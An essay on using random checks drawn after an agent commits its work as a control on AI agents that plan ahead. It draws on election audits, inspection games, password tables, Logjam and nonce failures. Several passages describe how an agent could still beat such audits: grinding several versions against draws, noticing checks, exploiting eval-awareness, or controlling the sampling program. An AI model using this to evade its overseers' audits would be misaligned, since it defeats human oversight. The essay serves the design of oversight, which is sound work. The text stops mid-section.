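# Temporal unpredictability as a control on AI agents that plan ahead of their overseers

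## What it means to rely on information that does not exist yet

A check is temporally unpredictable when its content depends on information that nobody has when the checked party must act. For example, after the counties hand in their records, an election office rolls dice to choose which ballots to re-examine. Similarly, a website sends a new random number with each login request, so that a recording of an earlier login cannot be reused. Even if the person or machine being checked is cleverer than the checker and has worked on the problem for longer, it cannot prepare for the particular value that will decide the check.

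Such checks are necessary because of planning agents, human or AI, which prepare before a check takes place and choose their actions with it in mind. Much of their advantage comes from pre-computation, the work they do before they know a challenge so that they can meet it with little effort when it comes. In 2026 people ask about this advantage in AI agents, which work through long tasks and may plan faster than anyone can review. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise when they are being evaluated and occasionally change their behaviour in response. An overseer who cannot out-think such an agent might still arrange to decide after it does.

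### Fix, draw, check

The control depends mainly on the order of events. The agent first submits its output in a form it can no longer change. Someone then draws a random value, and that value determines which parts of the output the overseer examines.

Take an agent that has produced 100 files, ten of them false, and an inspector with time to open five. If the agent learns which five before it hands the files over, it puts true files in those places and the inspector never catches it. An honest draw does not help if the inspector announces it first and collects the files afterwards. Now let the inspector draw after the agent has handed everything over. The agent escapes only if all five draws land on true files, and the chance of that is

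$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\frac{88}{98}\times\frac{87}{97}\times\frac{86}{96}\approx 0.584.$$

The inspector therefore catches the agent about 42% of the time, or 5% of the time if only one file is false. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) tabulates both cases, assuming that a reviewer who opens a bad item recognises it as bad.

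The agent has a 58% chance of escaping detection wherever it puts the ten false files, so even a year of planning does not improve its odds. Its one remaining choice is how many files to falsify. However, a single false file has just a 5% chance of being caught, and the overseer can raise that chance only by opening more files, not by choosing them more randomly.

An agent can hand over its work without showing it by publishing a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the data that fixes its contents. Commitments usually rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string and is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The agent publishes fingerprints of all 100 files, the inspector draws five, and the agent reveals those five so that anyone can compare them with their fingerprints.

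Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county with a suitable voting system uploads two hashed files by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election: a list of where every ballot is stored, and the machine's reading of every ballot. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a number of at least 20 digits. Before midnight, the Secretary of State publishes a list of the ballots selected using that number, which each county must pull from storage and compare with the machine's reading. The hashes don't protect the paper ballots, so the counties keep those in sealed containers and the auditors check the seals against custody logs. If the rolls took place on the ninth day, before the files were due, a clerk hiding a miscount would know which records had to match the paper and could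 leave the rest wrong.

The dice-rolling ceremony is now routine in election audits. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a roll of 20 dice, one for each digit. Georgia also rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026 to begin audits in 20 counties, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

Dice suit a public meeting. For audits that run more often, the draw can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random value at regular times, the same for everyone. The reference design from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a beacon emit 512 fresh random bits at a time, for example once a minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a general recipe for using one:

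1. The overseer publishes a statement $S$ of exactly what it will do with the beacon's value from a named future time $t$.
2. At time $t$ it takes the published value $R$ and computes $Z = \text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R)$, the hash of the two joined together.
3. It carries out the procedure in $S$, with $Z$ as the seed. A seed is the starting value from which a generator produces all its later numbers.

This order constrains the overseer as well as the agent. Auditors cannot pick a sample they prefer, and nobody can plausibly accuse them of having done so. NIST warns that a selected item may be unavailable and need replacing. If the statement does not cover this case, someone has to choose the replacement at their own discretion after the draw.

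Someone also has to prove that the commitment came before the draw. In Karamuk and colleagues' scheme, several independently run servers record when each commitment arrives and refuse any that comes too late for the draw. A dishonest server could backdate its record, so the scheme needs at least one honest server among those whose receipts the auditor demands. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, likewise draws its sample only after the provider has posted its evidence.

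### Not yet determined, or only hidden

A die that nobody has thrown and a number in a sealed envelope look alike to the agent, which knows neither. They fail in different ways. The number in the envelope exists, so somebody can steal it, buy it from the person who wrote it, or work it out from how that person usually picks numbers. Nobody can do that with the die. (Whether a throw is undetermined in a physicist's sense does not matter here. It is enough that nobody has the information and nobody could get it in time.)

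Much of the randomness that computers use is already determined but hidden, like a number in a sealed envelope. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. NIST's glossary entry *PRNG* defines it as a deterministic process. Even a cryptographic generator's output is unpredictable only to those who lack the seed, because anyone who has it can compute every later number. If an inspectorate uses one seed in January to schedule a year of visits, all the dates are fixed that month, and the December dates can leak at any time in the following eleven months.

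*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any question about a generator's randomness is a question about its seed. In Colorado's procedure, dice supply the seed, and a generator whose method is public uses it to produce the list of ballots. The seed does not exist before the thirteenth day, and after the last roll nothing is secret, so anyone can recompute the list. The generator removes the need to roll dice for every ballot, but all the unpredictability comes from the 20 digits of the seed.

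Some beacons publish values that did not exist earlier, while others publish values that were already determined but kept secret. A beacon that reads market prices publishes a value that was still undetermined an hour earlier. The beacon that Karamuk and colleagues use publishes a digital signature that a group of key holders produce together. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the keys determine the value long in advance, and it stays unpredictable unless enough key holders collude to compute it early. This may protect very well, but it relies on secrecy, and an overseer should judge it on that basis. For overseers who do not want to trust the beacon's operator, NIST describes a way to combine the two approaches. The overseer commits beforehand to a secret value and combines it with the beacon's, so that even a dishonest operator cannot foresee the seed.

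A planning agent with a head start can use its extra time and intelligence to uncover a value that already exists but is hidden, but neither helps it predict a value that has not been determined yet.

### Four ways to get ahead of a check

Besides predicting the value, the agent can influence it, prepare for every likely value, or notice the check as it begins.

A value is unpredictable if nobody can predict it better than chance before a stated time, whether by stealing a seed, guessing a badly chosen one or spotting a pattern. People easily confuse unpredictability with freshness. A nonce is a value meant to be used once, which ties a message or signature to one occasion. It prevents replay, the reuse of an old, once-valid message as if it were new. But one of NIST's definitions of *nonce* comes with a warning that a nonce "is not necessarily unpredictable". A counter that runs 1, 2, 3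 never repeats, so it stops an agent from reusing an old answer, but the agent can still predict the next value and prepare an answer in advance.

A random source is bias-resistant if nobody can steer its values towards an outcome they prefer. A source can be very hard to predict and still lack this property, because steering a value doesn't require knowing it in advance. Onofri and colleagues treat unpredictability and bias resistance as separate things for a verifier to establish. The cryptocurrency prices they use as a source are difficult to forecast, but a trader with enough money can still move them. An agent can also leave the source alone and take more tries, which cryptographers call grinding. Suppose the agent with ten false files could register five versions of its 100 files, wait for a separate draw on each, and show the inspector only a version whose draw missed every false file.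 It would escape detection about 99% of the time instead of 58%.

Preparing for every likely value works when there are few of them, or when one preparation serves for many. If an examiner picks one of twelve published questions by rolling a fair twelve-sided die, the draw is unpredictable, but the examiner learns little from it because a candidate can memorise all twelve answers. The number of possible draws can overstate how much preparation is needed. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five files from 100, yet an agent that can forge supporting papers for its ten false files needs only ten forgeries to prepare for all of them. The draw helps when preparing for everything would take more effort than doing the work honestly.

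Of an agent's options for evading a check, noticing it is the one that randomness does least to prevent. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, discusses ticket inspections in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus calculated that the rate of checking was roughly right, and that the fines should have covered the cost if passengers had responded as the theory predicts. He suggests that habitual fare dodgers may recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them. This is conjecture, and he also suggests another explanation, that the inspectors took too little account of when and how long different passengers travel.

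The passenger who spots an inspector can still react, but the agent with 100 files gains nothing from seeing the inspector walk in, because it has already handed the files over. Collecting the work before the check therefore prevents a reaction that random selection alone would allow, but an overseer can only do this with finished work. When the check is on conduct, the agent can still react. Tests of AI models are usually of this kind, because the model reads the test and then acts. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and not used in earnest, evaluation awareness. This awareness alone does not necessarily change how a model performs. When Hsu and Arnesen simply told agents that they were under evaluation, the agents' performance did not change significantly.

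### A secret outcome and a public policy

A random draw hides the outcome, but an agent can usually learn the policy behind it, meaning how often the overseer checks, from what list and with what odds. Either the overseer publishes the policy or the agent watches for long enough to estimate it. In Colorado's election audits, a county knows nearly everything beforehand except which ballots will be drawn. The state publishes its risk limit, the largest chance it will accept that a wrong result goes uncorrected, at least 32 days before an election. On the Friday after election day, a week before the counties upload their records, it names the contests that determine the size of the audit.

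An agent that can watch inspections may learn more than their odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer visits than days and an inspectee who can count the visits so far. Suppose there are two days and one visit, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with cheating. Choosing the day with a fair coin is a mistake, because the inspectee can behave on the first day and, if the visit comes then, cheat safely on the second. This works half the time. Von Stengel's formula puts the visit on the first day with probability one third. Waiting then succeeds only a third of the time, and cheating at once has the same expected value.

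The inspector loses nothing by publishing these odds. Von Stengel shows that when a detected violation harms both sides, an inspector who openly commits to the random schedule does better than one who cannot, because the inspectee then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

Once the agent knows the odds it can do a sum. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics names Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment as one of the first to treat law enforcement this way, as a matter of setting punishments and the probability of capture. In its simplest form, a check deters when

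$$\text{chance of being caught} \times \text{penalty} > \text{gain}.$$

In Avenhaus's example, the probability of a check times the fine equals the fare, so paying and dodging cost the passenger the same on average. If the fine is twenty times the fare, this means checking one ride in twenty. The agent with a single false file faces the same 5% chance of a check, so to deter it, the penalty must exceed twenty times what the file is worth to it. If a caught cheat also forfeits the gain, as Karamuk and colleagues assume, the penalty need only exceed nineteen times that value.

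Larger frauds are easier to catch but not always easier to deter. Submitting ten false files instead of one raises the chance of capture about eightfold, but it raises the gain tenfold if each file is worth the same to the agent. To deter all ten, the penalty must exceed 24 times the value of one file, so a penalty just large enough to deter one false file would not deter ten.

The calculation also holds only if the agent has something to lose and takes that loss into account. A company that submits false records can lose contracts and its reputation. It is much less clear what an AI agent can lose. If it has nothing to lose, a random draw can still catch its bad work but cannot discourage it.

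## Password tables and shared primes: attacks prepared in advance

Cryptographers can measure an attacker's head start by counting the steps the attacker takes before and after a challenge arrives. Stolen password lists are the simplest case. A careful website stores only a hash of each password. At login it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the list cannot feasibly reverse the hashes, but can hash one guess after another until a result matches. Because hash functions are public, the thief can do much of this hashing before stealing the list.

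### Storing the work in chains

If each password is one of $N$ possibilities, a thief who has not prepared may need $N$ guesses for every stolen hash. A thief with enough storage can hash all $N$ possibilities beforehand and then look up each stolen hash in a single step. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method between these extremes. After about $N$ steps of preparation, it needs about $N^{2/3}$ stored entries and $N^{2/3}$ steps per target. For a million possibilities, that is about 10,000 entries and 10,000 steps per target.

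The thief saves space by arranging the guesses in long chains and storing only the two ends of each. To build a chain, the thief hashes a password, turns the hash into another possible password by a fixed rule, hashes that, and so on. To reverse a stolen hash, the thief continues the chain from it until a stored endpoint turns up, then recomputes that endpoint's chain from the start to find the password just before the stolen hash. Two chains that reach the same value merge and cover the same passwords from then on. To limit this duplication, Hellman used about $N^{1/3}$ small tables, each with its own rule and $N^{1/3}$ chains of $N^{1/3}$ steps.

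Hellman estimated the cost of attacking DES, then the US encryption standard, which has about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible keys. A $4 million machine would prepare for about a year and then recover 100 keys a day, at roughly $10 per key. A search from scratch would cost about $5,000 per key. Preparation takes as many steps as one full search, so it is worthwhile only when the attacker has many targets or needs a key quickly.

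Oechslin (2003), in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, changed the rule at every step along a chain, in the same order for all chains. Two chains merge only if they reach the same value at the same step, so one table can hold many more of them. The result is called a rainbow table, with each rule as a colour. Using 1.4 gigabytes of tables on the hashes that Windows then used for passwords, Oechslin could recover 99.9% of the roughly 137 billion possible alphanumeric passwords in 13.6 seconds each. The best earlier method took 101 seconds.

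Such tables still work against old systems. In January 2026 Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, published a set for Net-NTLMv1, an outdated Windows login protocol. *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, 2026) explains that Mandiant's consultants keep finding the protocol in use, although specialists have known for over two decades that it is insecure. According to Privacy Guides' *Mandiant Releases Rainbow Tables for Outdated Windows NTLMv1* (2026), an attacker with the tables can recover an administrator's password in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. The tables recover 56-bit DES keys, and Hellman had budgeted $4 million for a machine to attack keys of that size.

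The method is also still improving. *Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) adds filters partway along the chains to expose most false trails early. In experiments, the filters cut the steps per target by a factor of 1.92 to 2.95 at equal storage, and the gain grows with the number of possibilities.

### What a salt does to the arithmetic

A prepared table works because every site that uses the same hash function turns the same password into the same hash. To prevent this, a site draws a random value, called a salt, when a user registers, mixes it with the password before hashing, and stores it unencrypted beside the hash. The salt protects the user without needing to be secret, because the thief did not have it while preparing the table.

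As Naor and Sieradzki note, a thief who wants to use rainbow tables against salted hashes needs a separate table for each salt. If each of those tables were as large as Oechslin's, preparing for every possible salt would take this much storage:

| Length of salt | Possible salts | Storage for all the tables |
|---|---|---|
| No salt | 1 | 1.4 gigabytes |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 5.7 terabytes |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 6 billion gigabytes |
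| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ gigabytes |

The hashing needed to build the tables grows in proportion to the number of possible salts. A 12-bit salt would have been a serious obstacle in 2003, but today the tables for every possible salt would fit on one large hard disk. Each extra bit doubles the thief's preparation and adds almost no work for the site.

The salt also has to differ between users. If a whole site shares one salt, a thief who learns it can build a single table and use it against everybody. *Hashmarks*, a 2023 proposal for publishing AI test questions with hashed answers, allows for one salt per application in its review of password practice but calls a separate salt per user the ideal.

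Separate salts also stop a thief from reusing work across users after the theft. Without salts, the thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every stolen hash. Openwall, which makes password-testing software, points out that for a very large unsalted list this may be quicker than using rainbow tables. If a million users each have their own salt, the thief must hash each guess a million times to try it on all of them.

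As in the election audits, timing matters. A site draws the salt at registration, perhaps years before a theft, so the salt is already fixed during those years, though hidden. It only prevents a thief from preparing before learning it, so if the salts leak before the hashes do, the thief can start preparing at once.

### Attackers who may store anything

The table above assumes that a thief builds one rainbow table per salt. A cleverer thief might find a compact set of precomputed data that helps with many salts at once. To rule this out, cryptographers need a limit that holds for every possible method, including those not yet invented.

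Cryptographers usually model a hash function as a random oracle, a function with random outputs that an attacker can learn only by asking for one value at a time. The standard model has no preparation stage. *Random Oracles and Auxiliary Input* (Unruh, 2007) adds one, in which the attacker studies the entire function and stores a limited amount of information about it, called advice, before receiving the challenge. Preparation time is unlimited, so any security that holds in this model holds however long the attacker has planned.

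Unruh proved that one can replace $S$ bits of advice with knowledge of the function at $P$ chosen points, treating all other points as random. This introduces an error of at most about $\sqrt{ST/P}$ when the attacker makes $T$ queries after the challenge. He conjectured that a moderate $P$ could make the error negligible. Dodis, Guo and Katz (2017), in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, disproved this by constructing an attack for which the error is at least $ST/24P$. They instead proved limits for particular uses of hash functions directly.

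Their bound for recovering a salted secret, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\text{chance of success} \lesssim \frac{ST}{KN} + \frac{T}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of equally likely passwords, $K$ the number of possible salts, $S$ the number of bits of stored advice and $T$ the number of hashes the thief computes after the theft. Guessing alone succeeds with probability about $T/N$, and preparation can add at most $ST/KN$. An unsalted system has $K = 1$, and each doubling of $K$ halves that maximum.

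Take Oechslin's 137 billion passwords and 1.4 gigabytes of storage, which is about 11 billion bits, and let the thief compute a million hashes after the theft. Without a salt, $ST/KN$ comes to about 80,000. A probability cannot exceed one, so the bound offers no protection at all, which fits with how well his tables worked. With a 64-bit salt the same quantity falls below one in 200 trillion. The thief's chance is then about one in 137,000, the same as for somebody who had prepared nothing. (These figures show the scale only, since the omitted constants would change them.)

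*Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) reduced the error in Unruh's replacement to about $ST/P$, which matches the attack that Dodis and colleagues had found. It also extended the result on salts from a few uses of hash functions to all of them. If a scheme is secure against attackers who have not prepared, adding a public salt from a large enough set makes it almost as secure against attackers with stored advice. This holds only if the salt is chosen after the attacker has written the advice and is included in every call to the hash function.

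The condition on every call matters because many hash functions process a message in blocks and feed the result of each block into the next. If the salt enters only at the start, an attacker can prepare collisions (pairs of messages with the same hash) for many intermediate values. The attacker then starts from the fresh salt and feeds in blocks until the calculation reaches one of those values. The stored collisions therefore help with many salts, even if each salt is unpredictable. Coretti and colleagues showed that for an $m$-bit hash this reduces the size of the attack from about $2^{m/2}$ to about $2^{m/3}$, counting both stored data and later steps.

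### Logjam: one prime for most of the servers

In 2015 researchers demonstrated Logjam, an attack on internet connections that attackers can prepare in advance when the value they need is not fresh. It targets Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets a browser and a server agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Both sides use a public prime $p$ and a public number $g$. The browser picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The server picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each can then compute $g^{ab} \bmod p$, which becomes their shared secret. To find it, an eavesdropper has to work out $a$ or $b$, a problem called the discrete logarithm.

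Attackers can prepare for connections that share a prime, even if both sides choose new secrets each time. In the number field sieve, the fastest known method for large primes, three of the four stages depend only on the prime $p$. These stages produce a database of logarithms that the attacker can reuse for every connection that uses $p$. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) remark in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the journal version of the Logjam study, that mathematical cryptographers knew this well but the people deploying the systems had apparently lost sight of it.

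The team first measured how widely servers shared primes by scanning the public internet and a list of the million most popular websites in March 2015. Of the 539,000 sites on the list that used encrypted connections, 8.4% still accepted the 512-bit primes that US export rules had required in the 1990s. One prime, written into many versions of the Apache web server software, accounted for 82% of these vulnerable sites, and a second for another 10%.

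Preparing for each of the two primes then took the researchers seven days. The early stages ran on 2,000 to 3,000 otherwise idle processor cores, and the rest took about five days on a 36-machine cluster. After that, recovering the secret of a single connection took a median of 70 seconds. Modern browsers no longer asked for such short primes, but the researchers found a flaw in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The flaw let an attacker who could alter messages make a connection use a short prime anyway.

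The remaining 8% of vulnerable sites used 463 different primes. At a week per prime, the same machines would have needed almost nine years to prepare for all of them, whereas two weeks had covered the other 92%. If every site had used its own prime, a single week's work could not have prepared an attack on most of the vulnerable sites. But 512-bit primes would still have been unsafe, because anyone with a cluster could attack a chosen server in a week. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation for each prime to about two days.

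In each TLS connection, the browser and the server each sent a fresh nonce, and the server signed both nonces and its prime. But the part of the attack that needed the most computation depended only on the prime, so the nonces did not make preparing in advance any less useful. A fresh value removes the advantage of preparation only if the heavy computation depends on that value.

Adrian and colleagues could only estimate what it would take to attack the 1024-bit primes then in common use. They thought special hardware costing about $13 million could do the advance work for one prime in a year, and that doing this for the most popular prime would let an attacker decrypt connections to about 66% of the servers for one common type of private network. They warned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. They also argued that leaked documents on the US National Security Agency's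 decryption of such networks fit this kind of attack, but accepted that the agency might have used other means.

Server operators could respond by generating their own primes or using longer ones. Adrian and colleagues recommended at least 2,048 bits and saw no apparent disadvantage in sharing a prime that is strong enough. Advice based on the study also led many operators to make their own primes. But a browser has no practical way to check that a server's custom values are free of a known weakness, as Aviram explains in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (2026), an internet standard published in July. Under the standard, browsers and servers should stop using this form of Diffie–Hellman in TLS 1.2, partly for that reason and partly because a few very large computations would still be enough to decrypt much of the traffic that relies on standard primes.

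### Weak passwords and short lists

A salt reduces $ST/KN$ but not $T/N$, so it cannot protect a password that is easy to guess. A machine that tries ten billion guesses a second can test all of Oechslin's 137 billion possibilities in 14 seconds, about as long as his lookup took, with no preparation and regardless of the salt's length. The bound also assumes that every password is equally likely, but real users choose some more often, and a thief tries those first. Separate salts make the thief repeat the search for each user, which helps a site that loses a million hashes but does little for a targeted user with a weak password.

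The same limit applies to tests of AI models. Under the scheme *Hashmarks* proposes, someone could hash likely answers in advance and look for matches when the test appears. A salt chosen after those hashes are computed makes them useless. But anyone who checks an answer against its hash must know the salt, so if a question has only four possible answers, they can hash all four and see which one matches.

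## Nonces and seeds that were repeated or could be guessed

Password tables and Logjam both take heavy computation in advance. Recording a message for later use takes far less. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) describes Ann, who signs a request to transfer funds with a key that only she knows. Eve cannot forge the signature, but she can copy the signed request and send it again next week. If the receiving machine checks only the signature, it makes the transfer twice.

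To stop such replays, designers put a value in each message that no earlier message should contain. Some of these values turned out to have been used before, or to be easier to guess than they looked, while the systems that relied on them kept working normally.

### An old key accepted as new

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed a protocol that lets two parties with no key in common agree on one. They assumed that an intruder could copy, alter, replay or invent any message on the network. Ann shares a long-term key $K_A$ with a trusted server, and Bob shares a long-term key $K_B$ with the same server. The server creates a session key $K$ for them to use in one conversation. Below, $\{X\}_K$ means $X$ encrypted so that it can be read only with the key $K$, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are nonces that Ann and Bob choose.

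1. Ann asks the server for a key to use with Bob: $\text{Ann}, \text{Bob}, N_A$.
2. The server sends Ann the session key and a sealed package for Bob: $\{N_A, \text{Bob}, K, \{K, \text{Ann}\}_{K_B}\}_{K_A}$.
3. Ann forwards the package, which she cannot open, to Bob: $\{K, \text{Ann}\}_{K_B}$.
4. Bob opens it and sends Ann a challenge under the new key: $\{N_B\}_K$.
5. Ann subtracts one and returns the result: $\{N_B - 1\}_K$.

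The server's reply to Ann contains the nonce she has just chosen, so an intruder cannot replay an earlier reply to make her reuse an old key. It also contains Bob's name, so she would notice if an intruder had changed the name in her request to make her talk to somebody else.

Needham and Schroeder recognised that Bob's position is weaker. Nothing in the package comes from him, so it could be a recording of an earlier one. He could remember every key Ann has used, but their protocol has him send a challenge instead. An intruder who has only recorded an earlier conversation cannot answer it, because the answer requires the session key.

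Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, considered an intruder who has obtained an old session key. Syverson explains that the intruder might have copied the package in step 3 and then had time to break the key. She sends Bob the old package, he accepts the key inside it as new, and she answers his challenge correctly because she knows that key. Bob now believes he is talking to Ann. The attack works however long the key took to break, as long as Bob's long-term key has stayed the same. His nonce was new, but it showed only that the other party held $K$ at that moment, and he needed to know when the server had issued $K$.

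In Denning and Sacco's repair, the server adds the time $T$ to its reply. The package becomes $\{K, \text{Ann}, T\}_{K_B}$ (Security Protocols Open Repository, *Denning-Sacco shared key*), and Bob rejects it if $T$ is too old by his own clock. The timestamp replaces both nonces, so the exchange takes three messages instead of five.

Timestamps require everyone to have a reliable clock, which is why Needham and Schroeder had avoided them. Bob also has to allow for slow delivery and for clocks that disagree, and within that allowance he may still accept an old message as new. The repository records an attack from 1997 in which an intruder sends Bob a second copy of a valid package and he takes it for a second request. Needham and Schroeder had already described a defence against such copies in 1978, for electronic mail, where the sender may be gone before the recipient can send a challenge.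 The recipient keeps a list of recent senders and timestamps and rejects any message whose sender and timestamp are already on it. The list stays short because the recipient can drop an entry once its timestamp is too old to be accepted.

In *Authentication Revisited*, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham answered the criticism with their own solution, in which Bob acts first and supplies a nonce that the server seals into his package. However, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) report in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* that most authentication services then in production used timestamps instead, including Kerberos, a login system from MIT, although some people had raised concerns about the practice.

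### What a correct answer proves

When Bob receives a correct answer to his challenge, he can conclude that somebody with the key produced it after he sent the challenge, but only if nobody could have guessed the nonce. If Eve could guess it, she could pose as Bob and collect Ann's answer in advance.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, wrote the inference as a formal rule:

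$$\frac{P \text{ believes fresh}(X) \qquad P \text{ believes } Q \text{ said } X}{P \text{ believes } Q \text{ believes } X}$$

In words, if $P$ has reason to think that statement $X$ is new and that $Q$ once made it, then $P$ may conclude that $Q$ believes it now. Bob cannot apply the rule to the package in the 1978 protocol, because he has no reason to think anything in it is new.

The rule also depends on $Q$ being honest. Burrows and colleagues assume that anyone who says something believes it at the time, because they reason only about trustworthy parties. If $Q$ was lying, the nonce shows only that the message is recent.

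When an overseer sends an AI agent a nonce and gets back a signed report containing it, the overseer learns only that the agent signed after the request. The agent may have written the rest of the report a month earlier, and the report may be false. To learn anything about the work, the overseer has to let the random value decide what the agent must show, as the dice do in an election audit.

Freshness also gives no protection when an attacker uses only new messages. Syverson finds that freshness checks alone protect only against "classic replays", in which the attacker reuses a message from an earlier exchange. An attacker can instead run two exchanges at once and carry messages from one into the other. In Syverson's demonstration of this attack on a published protocol, Ann ends up believing she has agreed on a key with Bob, who never took part.

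### Signatures that give away the signing key

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper with a warning that designs like theirs can easily contain very subtle mistakes, which everyday use would probably never reveal. Errors of this kind have affected digital signatures on a much larger scale. Bitcoin and many websites use ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The signer has one long-term signing key and picks a new secret number for each signature. Cryptographers call this number a nonce too, but its requirements are stricter than those for Bob's challenge. It must stay secret forever, and the signer must pick it so that every possible value, usually out of about $2^{256}$, is equally likely.

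Each signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the key and the nonce. Anyone who learns the nonce can solve the equation for the key. If the signer uses the same nonce for two messages, anyone who sees both signatures has two equations in the same two unknowns and can solve for the key. Each signature made with a partly predictable nonce leaks a little information about the key, and enough of these signatures can reveal it. In *Biased Nonce Sense*, Breitner and Heninger (2019) found in tests that 40 signatures could be enough to expose a key when only 8 of each nonce's 256 bits were predictable.

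They then examined signatures that were already public, in the ledgers of three cryptocurrencies and in scans of internet servers, and counted the keys that bad nonces had exposed:

| Where the signatures came from | Signatures collected | Keys exposed by partly predictable nonces | Keys exposed by repeated nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 976 million | 302 | 1,296 |
| Ethereum | 311 million | 1 | 3 |
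| Ripple | 218 million | 0 | 1 |
| SSH (remote login) servers | 197 million | 4 | 34 |
| HTTPS (secure web) servers | 50 million | 0 | 7 |

These are small shares. The tests required keys that had signed more than once. About 40 million Bitcoin keys had, so the 1,598 exposed keys are roughly one in 25,000. Of the 1,296 keys with repeated nonces, 918 had used one particular value that people seem to have chosen on purpose, apparently to clear out tiny leftover sums. Without those 918 keys, the share is closer to one in 60,000.

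Most of the accidents came from a few programming errors. Of the 302 keys with partly predictable nonces, 280 had used nonces of 64 bits instead of 256. The likely cause was a July 2014 update to bitcore, a software library from the payment company BitPay, which set the length of its nonces to 64 bits. The developers corrected this within a month, but Breitner and Heninger found short nonces in the Bitcoin ledger until June 2015, presumably because other companies had built products on the library and were slow to update them. Signatures made with the short nonces were still valid, so no failures prompted anyone to update sooner.

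Thieves already knew about repeated nonces. Nearly every Bitcoin account exposed by one was empty by the time Breitner and Heninger looked, and they concluded that several parties regularly search the ledger for repeats. One exception held about $110,000 in donations. Spending from it required three of five keys, and a repeated nonce had exposed only one. The accounts exposed by partly predictable nonces still held about $54 in total. Breitner and Heninger take this as a sign that thieves had not yet found that flaw, though the sum may have been too small for many of them to bother stealing.

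They recount two earlier failures that began with the supply of random numbers. In 2013 a faulty generator in Android, Google's phone software, produced repeated nonces, and people blamed it for thefts from Bitcoin users. In 2015 researchers discovered that a Bitcoin app was giving different users the same private keys. The app took its seeds from the website random.org, which some months earlier had begun to answer such requests with a redirect to a new address instead of a random number. The app carried on without one. An auditor whose program fetches a value from an outside service can make the same mistake, so the program should stop if it doesn't receive a valid new value.

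In 2026 a similar fault came to light in jsrsasign, a JavaScript library for signatures and encryption. The entry *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M* (2026) describes it in the AI company Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by its model Claude. The library checked for a secure random generator only where web browsers provide one, and its version for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, had an empty stand-in there. It therefore fell back on an ordinary, non-secure generator and clock readings, even though recent versions of Node.js include a secure generator.

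As a result, the state of the ordinary generator when the program loaded determined every nonce and private key that the library produced on Node.js. An attacker who worked out that state could recover a signing key from a single signature and forge signatures for as long as the key stayed in use. Claude found the flaw by reading the code, and according to the entry, nobody had yet reproduced it on a running system. Calif, a security firm, judged the finding genuine and rated it high severity. The ledger dates both the report to the library's maintainer and the patch to 12 April 2026. Anthropic published a commitment to its analysis in May and revealed the text in August.

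Breitner and Heninger recommend computing each nonce from the signing key and the message by a fixed rule, which needs no randomness at signing, and the Anthropic entry recommends the same. Different messages then get different nonces, and nobody without the key can compute them. The signer can predict the nonces, but this does no harm because they only have to be unpredictable to outsiders. An overseer's challenge, by contrast, has to be unpredictable to the agent that must answer it.

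### Hot Lotto: draws that one man could predict

Eddie Tipton was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the American lottery Hot Lotto. According to Verdict, a technology news site, he won its jackpot by rigging the random number generator with a rootkit, a kind of software that hides its presence on a computer. His code made the draws predictable only on certain dates. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

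The lottery correctly required players to choose their numbers before the draw and did not let them change their choices afterwards. But on Tipton's dates, the outcome was unpredictable only to people who did not know about the code. Someone who tested the machine on any other day would have seen it work as an ordinary generator. Statistical tests of the winning numbers could not have shown whether somebody knew them beforehand, because such tests only look for patterns in the numbers.

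The person who writes or maintains the program that draws a sample can therefore defeat an audit without touching the records. An overseer who lets an AI agent maintain the sampling program for audits of its own work gives the agent the same opportunity Tipton had. Public dice rolls and beacons run jointly by several independent organisations avoid this.

### Curve seeds traced to a clock

ECDSA signatures depend on an elliptic curve, an equation whose coefficients are public. NIST published a set of standard curves in 2000, including P-256, which now helps secure much of the web. To make each curve, its designers hashed a 20-byte seed and used the result to set one of the coefficients. NIST printed the seeds in the standard so that anyone could repeat the calculation. The seeds came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain how it had chosen them.

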